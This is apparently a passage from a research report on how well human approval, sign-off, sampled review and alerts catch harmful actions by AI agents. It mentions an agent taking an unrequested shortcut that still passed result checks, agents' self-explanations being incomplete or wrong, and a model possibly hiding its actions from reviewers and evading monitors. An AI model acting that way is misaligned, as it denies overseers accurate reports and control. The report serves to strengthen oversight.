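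Being stricter does little good if the office manager leaves most requests unread. Fewer prompts, prompts that don't all look alike, breaks, and time free of competing tasks should help the manager stop more harmful requests without blocking many more harmless ones.

Some managers read every request but still approve the odd-looking ones. Practice on harmful examples with immediate feedback can make them more willing to refuse, and so can giving them an easier way to do it, such as sending a payment back with a question. Both also lead managers to stop more legitimate requests, and being more willing to refuse can't make up for lost skill or context.

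Letting harmless requests run without approval should help with both attention and threshold. If 1,000 requests include two harmful ones, and fixed rules can safely let 900 of the harmless ones run without asking, the manager has a tenth as many prompts to read and the share that are harmful rises from 0.2% to 2%. But an automatic reviewer that removes mostly harmful requests makes the remaining harm rarer and so easier to miss. No one has shown the benefit with agents. Yan's participants refused no more overreach after automatic review, though harm was common in that study to begin with.

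## What does signing off finished work catch?

Signing off finished work avoids some of the conditions that tire approvers. An office manager who checks the month's payments all at once can do it in a quiet hour, without prompts interrupting other work. Seeing the payments side by side also makes two payments to one supplier under different bank details stand out. But the money has already gone, the record of what the agent did may be longer than anyone will read, and objecting means reopening work that looks complete.

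In the experiments closest to this situation, people caught between a third and a little over half of the errors in finished AI work.

### Checking an agent's completed tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

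In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

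The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may just have been easier. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This might be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows a sensible plan but can hide a mistake in carrying out one step.

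In the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the checklist to the full record and compared it with the ordinary record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
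| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate did not change. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants rejected fewer correct answers, and a difference of two decisions could easily be chance. The saving in time could be chance too, because the 95% interval for the effect includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, but the display's design could plausibly explain the rise. When the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, so participants saw the agent's mistake presented as a completed check.

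The 54% is probably higher than ordinary sign-off would achieve. Participants knew their job was to find errors, spent almost four minutes on each answer and could search the web themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in daily life. The errors were also in the answer they were judging, and an answer might not show a harmful action the agent took along the way, such as emailing a private file to a stranger.

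### Results that look right

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case where checking the result would have missed an agent's shortcut. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the permitted margin and would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had produced the numbers.

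This is one anecdote from a team whose job is to evaluate agents, so we can't tell from it how common such shortcuts are. But it shows that a correct result is weak evidence of a correct method. The same shortcut would give a wrong answer for most other groups of flies, but a manager who had signed off the first analysis would have good reason to trust the agent with the next one.

Checking an agent's method means reading a long record. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, to produce an answer of two city names. A reader might still not learn why the agents chose a tool or dropped a constraint. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong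 in ways that are hard to detect.

Automatic tests don't close this gap. To build a benchmark of AI monitors, Sun, Yan and colleagues (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026) made 500 software changes that each broke a documented behavior but passed the existing tests. One change replaced exact matching with approximate matching in a scoring program, which alters what every score means. A reviewer who relied on the tests would have approved it.

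Many people who sign off agents' work may have no record to consult. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, only 20% said they log or audit their agents' actions.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

Doctors who send replies drafted by an AI system have better conditions for review than most people who sign off finished work, because the message is short and hasn't reached the patient yet. In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One gave outdated vaccination advice, and another treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

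Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the erroneous drafts without any edits, and at least 65% missed each error. At least one doctor in five therefore edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. A company that counted edits as evidence of careful review would overrate these doctors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors overall missed an average of two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four, and 90% said they trusted the drafts.

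The doctors were in a simulation, where a mistake hurts nobody. With real patients, they might take more care, but they might also have less time. Errors and superfluous details in drafts can leave doctors with more editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A doctor who corrects everything may lose the time the drafts were meant to save.

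Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also points out that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. That may explain part of the contrast. Speech recognition tends to produce words that look out of place, and a clinician who dictated a note knows what it should contain. The reply about the stomach bug read well, and its fault was an omission.

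### Agent-written code

Programmers have the most experience signing off agents' work, but few studies directly measure how many faults they find. Most studies count reviews, comments or later repairs instead.

Many of agents' changes get no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that people review agents' pull requests less often than other people's, although the gap is narrowing.

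*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company as it tried to double its output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
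- The share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share that a person approved without comment stayed near 50%.
- The share that an automatic reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't show what share of problems they caught. But it seems unlikely that people who doubled their reviewing read each change as closely as before.

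The evidence on time is mixed. In this company, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. In open-source projects, however, agents' work tends to merge faster. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of 0.03 hours (about two minutes) for agents' performance improvements and 2.65 hours for human ones. Two minutes is too short to review a substantial change properly, though the person who merged it may have watched the agent write it. None of these figures measures time spent reading, because a pull request can wait for days before someone opens it.

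Reviewers reject some of this work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, and merged more than half of the accepted agent changes unchanged. As with single actions, an approval rate doesn't measure how many of the faulty changes reviewers rejected.

Developers believe they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. But Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions, and labeling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions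 when the code was complex, which is a concern because agents' changes are often large. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

If thinner review were letting more faults through, one might expect developers to revert (undo) more merged changes. He and colleagues found no such increase, and the share of reverts even fell slightly. Other studies find differences between agents but no general problem:

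- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and those of another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. Three other agents did not differ measurably from people.
- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 1.6% of human ones. For the agent OpenHands, the rate was 34% higher than for people.

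This is fairly good evidence that obviously broken code wasn't being merged in large amounts, but much weaker evidence about what reviewers catch. Reverts could stay flat because the agents write sound code, because the automatic reviewers took over the work, or because the human comments that disappeared had rarely been about serious faults. Reverts also count only the faults that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change, so they leave out any security hole that nobody has found.

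### What a second approver adds

Companies often respond to weak checking by adding another checker. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG/CR-1278, that includes estimates of how often a checker fails to detect someone else's error. The estimates are part of a method called THERP (technique for human error rate prediction).

| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
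|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 5% |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Check by a second checker on a routine task | 50% |

These estimates rest heavily on expert judgment, and the handbook allows each to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They suit tasks such as comparing a valve's position with a list, where the checker knows exactly what a correct result looks like. An approver who has to work out the right answer has a harder job than the table describes. People who check AI work do much worse than the estimates. Participants with Magentic-UI missed 46% of wrong answers, close to the upper limit of 50% for a routine check with written materials, and the doctors missed about 67% of the erroneous drafts.

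The 50% for a second checker allows for dependence between the two checkers' misses, which THERP grades in five levels. The formulas below give the chance that the second checker misses an error the first one missed, where N is the chance that the second would miss it when working alone. The last two columns assume that each checker working alone misses 10% of errors.

| Dependence | Formula | Second checker also misses | Both miss |
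|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Analysts choose the level of dependence partly by judging how closely the two people work together in time and place. Adding a second reviewer with the same 54% catch rate as the Magentic-UI participants would raise the combined rate to about 66% under high dependence, or to 79% if the two reviewers were independent.

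Even approvers who work separately can be highly dependent, meaning that when one misses a problem, the other is likely to miss it too. Anthropic's testers missed 95% of the dangerous commands that its automatic reviewer missed, close to the 93% that the formula for high dependence predicts.

#### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug, so the formulas can be compared with practice. In a 2018 randomized trial, Douglass and colleagues planted two errors and had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient. Nurses caught the wrong vial in 54% of cases with a single check and 100% with a double check. For a wrong dose, the rates were 9% and 33%. Both double-check rates are higher than the 79% and 17% expected if the two nurses caught errors independently, but with about 20 pairs in each group, the intervals around these rates are very wide.

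Double checks worked differently on the real wards of a children's hospital, where Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses for a study published in 2021. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 1% got an independent one. Another 92.5% got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had just worked out. Doses with a primed check were not significantly less likely to involve an error than those with an incomplete check or none (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). If the second nurse had caught half of the errors, as the handbook's 50% implies, the ratio would have been 0.5 or lower, which is outside that interval.

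When the check was optional, doses that were checked had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71), perhaps because a nurse who asks for a second opinion wants to know the answer. However, the comparison is observational, and nurses may have skipped the check for simple doses. An approver does a primed check if they read the agent's summary, or a colleague's "looks fine to me", before looking at the work.

#### The Revlon payment

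THERP counts no added protection from checkers beyond the second on a routine task, and a Citibank payment in August 2020 illustrates why. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $894 million, most of it the bank's own money.

The bank's software could make this interest payment only by treating the whole loan as repaid, with the principal diverted to an internal account. Diverting it required filling in three fields, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three believed one field was enough.

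If each of the two checks had independently missed 10% of errors, only 1% of errors would have got past both. One famous failure can't disprove that figure, because nobody hears about the errors that checkers stop. But on this error the three people's judgments were completely dependent. Each compared the screen with the same wrong idea of how the software worked, and ten more colleagues with that idea would have approved the screen too. Someone who checked the total about to leave the bank would have used different evidence and wouldn't have needed to understand the three fields.

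Citibank's staff approved the payment before it went out, so this was a failure of blocking pre-approval. Sign-off by several people has the same weakness if they all read one summary.

### How much a late catch is worth

Citibank discovered its mistake the next day but still spent years in litigation. Some lenders sent the money back, while others kept about $500 million, and a US court at first ruled that they could. The bank won on appeal in September 2022, two years after the payment.

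The value of a late catch depends on how much of the loss is still reversible when someone finds the problem:

share of harm averted = catch rate × share of the loss still reversible

The table applies this to the small company's agent, using the 54% catch rate from the Magentic-UI study and invented figures for what the company could still reverse.

| Harmful action | Loss still reversible | Harm averted |
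|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder that has a backup | 95% | 51% |
| Pays a forged invoice, which the manager finds the same day | 70% | 38% |
| Pays a forged invoice, which the manager finds after three weeks | 10% | 5% |
| Emails the salary spreadsheet to an outside address | 0% | 0% |

Discovering that the agent leaked the spreadsheet still has some value, because the company can warn its staff and stop the agent from doing it again. If the agent had leaked a password, the company could limit the damage by changing it, but couldn't undo the leak.

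By the same formula, sign-off protects better than asking first if the reversible share of the loss is larger than the catch rate before the action divided by the catch rate afterwards. If people answer prompts as Anthropic's testers did, catching 13.6%, then sign-off that catches 54% prevents more harm whenever over a quarter of the loss is reversible. If they answer as Yan's participants did when asked to approve every action, catching 60%, sign-off can't do better even if the whole loss is reversible. These catch rates come from different tasks, so the thresholds are only rough. They suggest that a tired developer's approvals add little protection for files under version control, which keeps old copies, but that a payment deserves a careful check before it is sent.

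Fewer of the agent's actions can be undone as time passes, so the timing of a sign-off can matter as much as how careful it is. If the company keeps backups for 14 days and the manager signs off once a month, about half of the agent's deletions will be unrecoverable by the time the manager reviews them.

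## What does reviewing a sample of actions catch?

Reviewing every action at the end of the month is impractical once an agent takes more actions than anyone can read. Suppose the small company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and the office manager has time to open 500, chosen at random. If the manager recognizes 60% of the harmful actions they open, this 5% sample catches 3% of all harmful actions on average (0.05 × 0.60). The manager would have a 97% chance of missing a single email that leaked the salary spreadsheet.

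Sampling is more useful for finding a fault that keeps recurring and for estimating how often the agent does harm.

### Faults that repeat

Call the sampled share s and the reviewer's recognition rate d. Each time a fault occurs, the review finds it with probability sd and misses it with probability 1 − sd. If the occurrences are independent, all k of them escape with probability (1 − sd)^k, so

chance of finding the fault within k occurrences = 1 − (1 − sd)^k

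The table uses a recognition rate of 60%.

| Times the fault has occurred | 0.2% sample | 5% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| 25 | 3% | 53% | 96% |
| 50 | 6% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 11% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If the agent pays the same false supplier every Friday, reviewing a 5% sample has an even chance of finding it within 23 weeks and a 90% chance within 76 weeks. The chance within a year is 79%, but the company would still make about half of the 52 payments on average. These figures assume that the manager reviews each week's sample before the next Friday. The sample will probably also include a fault that occurs 100 times in one afternoon, but all 100 will have happened by the time anyone looks.

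The formula is optimistic because it assumes that a reviewer who missed a fault last week still has a 60% chance of recognizing it this week. A forged invoice that looked genuine once will probably look genuine again. In the extreme case, the manager always recognizes 60% of faults and never recognizes the other 40%. The chance of finding a fault within 100 occurrences is then 60% instead of 95%. A larger sample barely raises that chance, and a different reviewer would help more.

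### What a clean sample shows

If the manager reads the 500 actions and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.6% of all actions are harmful. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when a random sample of n actions contains no harmful ones. If a share p of all actions were harmful, the sample would contain none of them with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n.

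That limit assumes the reviewer never misses a harmful action. If the reviewer recognizes only a share d of the harmful actions in the sample, the limit is 3/(nd). With d at 60%, it rises to 1%, or 100 harmful actions a month. The reviewer would find nothing in about 5% of months with 100 harmful actions, and in 55% of months with 20.

This manager would need 5,000 clean items, or ten months of samples, to show that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful. The agent's model may well change in that time, and the early samples would then describe a different agent. The limit also applies only to how often harm occurs, not how severe it is, so one harmful payment in 10,000 could still empty the company's account.

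The same correction applies when reviewers do find harm in the sample. If they find three harmful actions among 500, the estimated true rate is about 1% (3 ÷ 500 ÷ 0.6), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3%.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use similar arithmetic for a different kind of review. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research at AI companies and question the people responsible, to see whether anyone understands the work. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed. These numbers assume that auditors always recognize a failure. If they recognize only 60% of failures, the numbers rise to 29 and 152. The scheme can detect a widespread loss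 of understanding, as intended, but harmful agent actions are probably much rarer than one in 20, so finding one would take a larger sample.

### Choosing which actions to review

In a random sample, every action has the same chance of selection, so it is the simplest basis for estimating a rate, and nobody can predict which actions the reviewer will open. However, the reviewer spends most of their time on harmless, routine actions.

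A stratified sample divides the actions into groups and takes a set number from each. Suppose the company's 10,000 actions are 400 payments, 1,600 emails and 8,000 file operations. A random 5% sample would include about 20 payments. If the manager instead checks 200 payments, 200 emails and 100 file operations, the chance of finding a given forged invoice rises from 3% to 30%. The chance of finding a given harmful file operation falls to less than 1%. To estimate the overall rate of harm from this sample, the manager has to weight each group's rate by the group's size.

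Risk-weighted sampling gives each action a score, perhaps from an automatic reviewer, so that the sample is more likely to include suspicious actions. Suppose 20 of the month's 10,000 actions are harmful. The manager reads 400 of the 1,000 highest-scoring actions and 100 of the other 9,000. The benefit depends on how many of the 20 harmful actions are in the top 1,000.

| Risk score | Harmful actions in the top 1,000 | Harmful actions found, on average | Catch rate |
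|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 of 20 | 3.9 | 19% |
| No better than chance | 2 of 20 | 0.6 | 3% |
| Misleading | 0 of 20 | 0.1 | 0.7% |

If a score is unrelated to harm, using it to choose which actions to review catches as many harmful actions, on average, as choosing at random. It catches fewer when harmful actions look safer than ordinary ones, which could easily happen with fraud. For example, if the score rises with the size of a payment, a forger who keeps invoices small will stay out of the top-scoring group.

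Even a good score makes a clean result less informative about the rest of the actions. If the manager finds no harmful actions among the 100 low-scoring ones, the corrected rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% for that group, or 450 harmful actions. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues would keep some audits random or stratified so that auditors can follow trends, and would choose others by signs of risk.

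Real risk signals may be fairly weak. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. If the same held for harmful actions, a manager who sampled only from such conversations would at best double the catch rate, from 3% to about 6%.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers have used sampling for about a century to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Under a common plan from the international standard ISO 2859-1, an inspector tests 80 items from a batch of 501 to 1,200 and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. The plan accepts about 95% of batches in which 1% of items are defective, and 23% of batches in which 5% are. An inspector who recognized only 60% of defects would accept 57% of the batches with 5% defective items.

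The batch waits while the inspector works, so this kind of sampling can prevent harm as well as find it. The company could do the same by holding each day's payments until the manager has checked some of them. But the plan is meant for defect rates of around a percent, where a few bad items in a batch are tolerable. If a batch of 1,000 payments contains one forged invoice, a sample of 80 includes it 8% of the time, and the manager would recognize it in about 5% of such batches. Even a rule that rejected the batch after a single bad item would let about 95% of them through.

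### Peer review in radiology

Radiologists review samples of one another's reports, which is closer to judging an agent's actions than measuring a machine part is. The error rates they record depend heavily on how they do the review. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an error rate of 3% to 5% in day-to-day work and an average of 30% in retrospective studies.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of cases. Retrospective studies often begin with patients who turned out to be ill, so there is something to miss in every case, whereas many everyday scans are normal. What the reviewer knows also matters. In one of the studies listed, radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, compared with 75% for reviewers who knew. If the signs were really there in 75%, the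 uninformed reviewers found a little over half of them. That probably underestimates their skill, because hindsight can also make people see things that nobody could reasonably have reported. Like the uninformed reviewers, someone sampling an agent's log doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

Senior doctors who check trainees' scan reports disagree more often than the everyday error rate would suggest. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 examinations, and *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* in 14% of 1,250. Only about 6% were serious in each study. Trainees no doubt make more mistakes, but reviewers may also find it easier to correct a trainee than a colleague. A low discrepancy rate in peer review therefore doesn't by itself show whether the work was good, the reviewers were lenient or the reviewers couldn't see the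 errors.

Reviewers also skip cases. In the pilot described in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, reviewers completed 76% of 2,241 selected cases, and individual completion rates ranged from 26% to 100%. At 76%, a planned 5% sample becomes a 3.8% sample. The sample also stops being random if reviewers skip the long or awkward cases, as a manager with many agent logs to review might.

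### Sampled review of AI agents

One of the clearest published schemes covers an agent that renews prescriptions. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
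- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

If physicians recognize 60% of the inappropriate renewals they review, they find 60% of all inappropriate renewals in the earlier phases but only 3% to 6% in the third, even though the agent is the same. The earlier phases are supposed to justify that drop. But even if physicians found no inappropriate renewals among all 1,250 patients in those phases, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%. Doctronic's founders said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). If 20,000 did, a 0.4% rate would mean inappropriate renewals for 80 of them. A monthly review may also come after a patient has taken most of a 30-day supply.

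The company's public descriptions differ from the agreement. Nolan reports that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would provide much more evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company would begin sampling 10% of cases in the second phase. Seven months into the program, sampling had not begun and physicians were still reviewing every case. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended. The other 9% is not a rate of harm, because most of those disagreements were requests for more information that a second physician thought unnecessary.

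Under Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the agent's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before sampling starts, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Legion could pass with up to four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. These thresholds test the agent, but Legion would also meet them if physicians agreed with every decision without reading it.

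AI companies have too many logs for people to review more than a small fraction, so software usually scans them first and people see what it flags. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' work sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts that went to people for review, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. People therefore examined at most about one session in 10,000 through these alerts. This is an extreme form of risk-weighted sampling, and reviewers can catch only the harmful sessions that the software passes to them.

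That share is mostly unknown. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks still reach a person after later filters. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged everything employees reported independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about such monitoring, and it recommends that companies disclose what share of activity they monitor in each setting.

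Sampling can cover very little of the activity in which serious incidents occur. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its operations where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. At that rate, even a reviewer who recognized every incident they saw would have only a 1 in 500 chance of catching any given one.

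With complete logs, a company can still search for harm later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Anthropic used its own models for much of the work. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person working full time more than 75 years. The search found an incident from January, but not until August. The small company's search is much easier. Once the manager finds one payment to the false supplier, a search of the payment records will find the rest, so finding one in a sample can be worth far more than recovering that payment alone.

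### Whether audits deter harm

Reviewing people's actions can also prevent harm, because someone who expects an audit may behave better. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known experiment, which studied road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come. When the roads were finished, engineers dug up samples to estimate their real cost, and Olken compared that with the villages' reported spending.

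Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. So audits do deter people, but the experiment is weak support for sparse sampling, because the 27.7% loss occurred under a 4% chance of audit. Even guaranteed audits left most of the loss in place, partly because auditors seldom found evidence strong enough for a prosecution. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to relatives, which suggests that some switched to a form of corruption that was harder to punish.

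Reviewing a sample of actions may not deter a software agent. Deterrence works on someone who knows about the audit, dislikes the consequences and chooses whether to do harm. An agent that misreads an instruction doesn't choose to do harm. With prompt injection, the company would have to deter the outsider who planted the text, and someone who forged an invoice loses little if a reviewer finds it after the company has paid. A model that pursued a goal of its own might respond to the threat of review, but it could respond by hiding its actions.

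There is little direct evidence on this. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one participant asked how OpenAI tests its monitor against attempts to evade it. Another replied that a model would first have to plan such an attempt, and that monitors would probably detect the planning. If today's agents give little thought to being watched, they are unlikely either to evade an audit or to behave better because of one.

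Companies can correct an agent more reliably than they can deter it. After the manager finds the false supplier, the company can add a fixed rule that blocks payments to it in every later run, whereas a village official who is caught once may try something else.

Audits may still influence the people who run and approve agents. Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits to encourage researchers to understand AI-written work. They cite evidence that people who feel accountable check more, though the accountability imposed on airline pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. One layer of checking can also weaken another. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalyzed the Indonesian experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that encouraging villagers to monitor spending reduced the losses only in villages where no audit was due. If office staff react the same way, announcing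 sampled review may make the people who approve individual actions less careful.

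## What does notifying a person catch, if nothing waits for an answer?

A notice can reach the office manager while there is still time to stop an action, whereas a sampled review usually comes days later. But the action goes ahead unless the manager objects, so if the manager is on the phone when a notice about a payment arrives, the payment goes out.

### The race between notice and harm

Call the time from the notice until the harm becomes irreversible the window, W. Within that window the person has to notice the message (N), understand what is wrong (U) and act (A):

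chance of being in time = P(N + U + A < W)

These times vary from one notice to the next, so comparing averages isn't enough. A manager who needs 22 minutes on average will still sometimes meet a 10-minute deadline.

In the earlier example of the small company, which used invented figures, blocking pre-approval stopped 29% of harmful actions. If the manager judges notices as accurately as requests, notification stops 29% multiplied by the chance that the manager cancels in time. Suppose the manager takes 20 minutes on average to see a notice, and is equally likely to see it in each minute that it waits. The manager then needs another two minutes to understand the problem and cancel the action. For a window of W minutes, where W is more than two, the chance of canceling in time is 1 − e^(−(W − 2)/20).

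| Agent action | Window | Chance of being in time | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email that leaves within seconds | 5 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Payment that the manager can cancel for a short time | 10 minutes | 33% | 10% |
| Payment that the manager can cancel for longer | 1 hour | 94% | 27% |
| Deleted folder that stays in the trash | 30 days | Almost 100% | 29% |

In this example, an hour's delay protects almost as well as blocking. But the formula overstates how well the manager would catch bad payments, because nobody sees notices at a constant rate. A payment the agent starts at six on a Friday evening may have gone through long before anyone looks.

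With the 10-minute window, the main problem is how long the manager takes to see the notice. Taking one minute instead of two to understand and cancel the action would raise the chance of cancelling in time only from 33% to 36%. Seeing notices after 10 minutes on average instead of 20 would raise it from 33% to 55%. A 30-second window is nearly useless with either improvement. Even a manager who could understand and cancel within 10 seconds would stop only about one harmful action in 200.

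### Alarm floods

Control room operators at refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this race for decades. An alarm alerts them when a temperature, pressure or level passes a limit. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out.

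Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give numbers for "early enough" in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. They say the operator's deadline should fall no later than halfway to the point where the process becomes dangerous. It should also allow more than five minutes for a problem the operator can handle from the control room, and more than 10 for one that requires going out into the plant. Deciding what to do takes up much of this time. They cite Swain's nuclear data, in which operators have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with 10 minutes to think and a 99% chance with 40. Diagnosing a complicated problem could therefore use up a whole 10-minute window before the operator takes any action.

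An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the usual definition, in which a flood begins when the rate rises above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it falls below five. The Centre combines targets from EEMUA 191 (a guide by an association of equipment users), the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682.

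| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

The average is so low because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. The targets are meant for large plants with a central control room, and the Centre suggests that smaller plants and other industries may need to adjust them. Of the documents behind these targets, IEC 62682 contains requirements, but EEMUA 191 has none that a plant could claim to meet, as IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) points out.

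Some plants have missed the targets by a huge margin. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators normally faced three or four hundred alarms a day and investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes.

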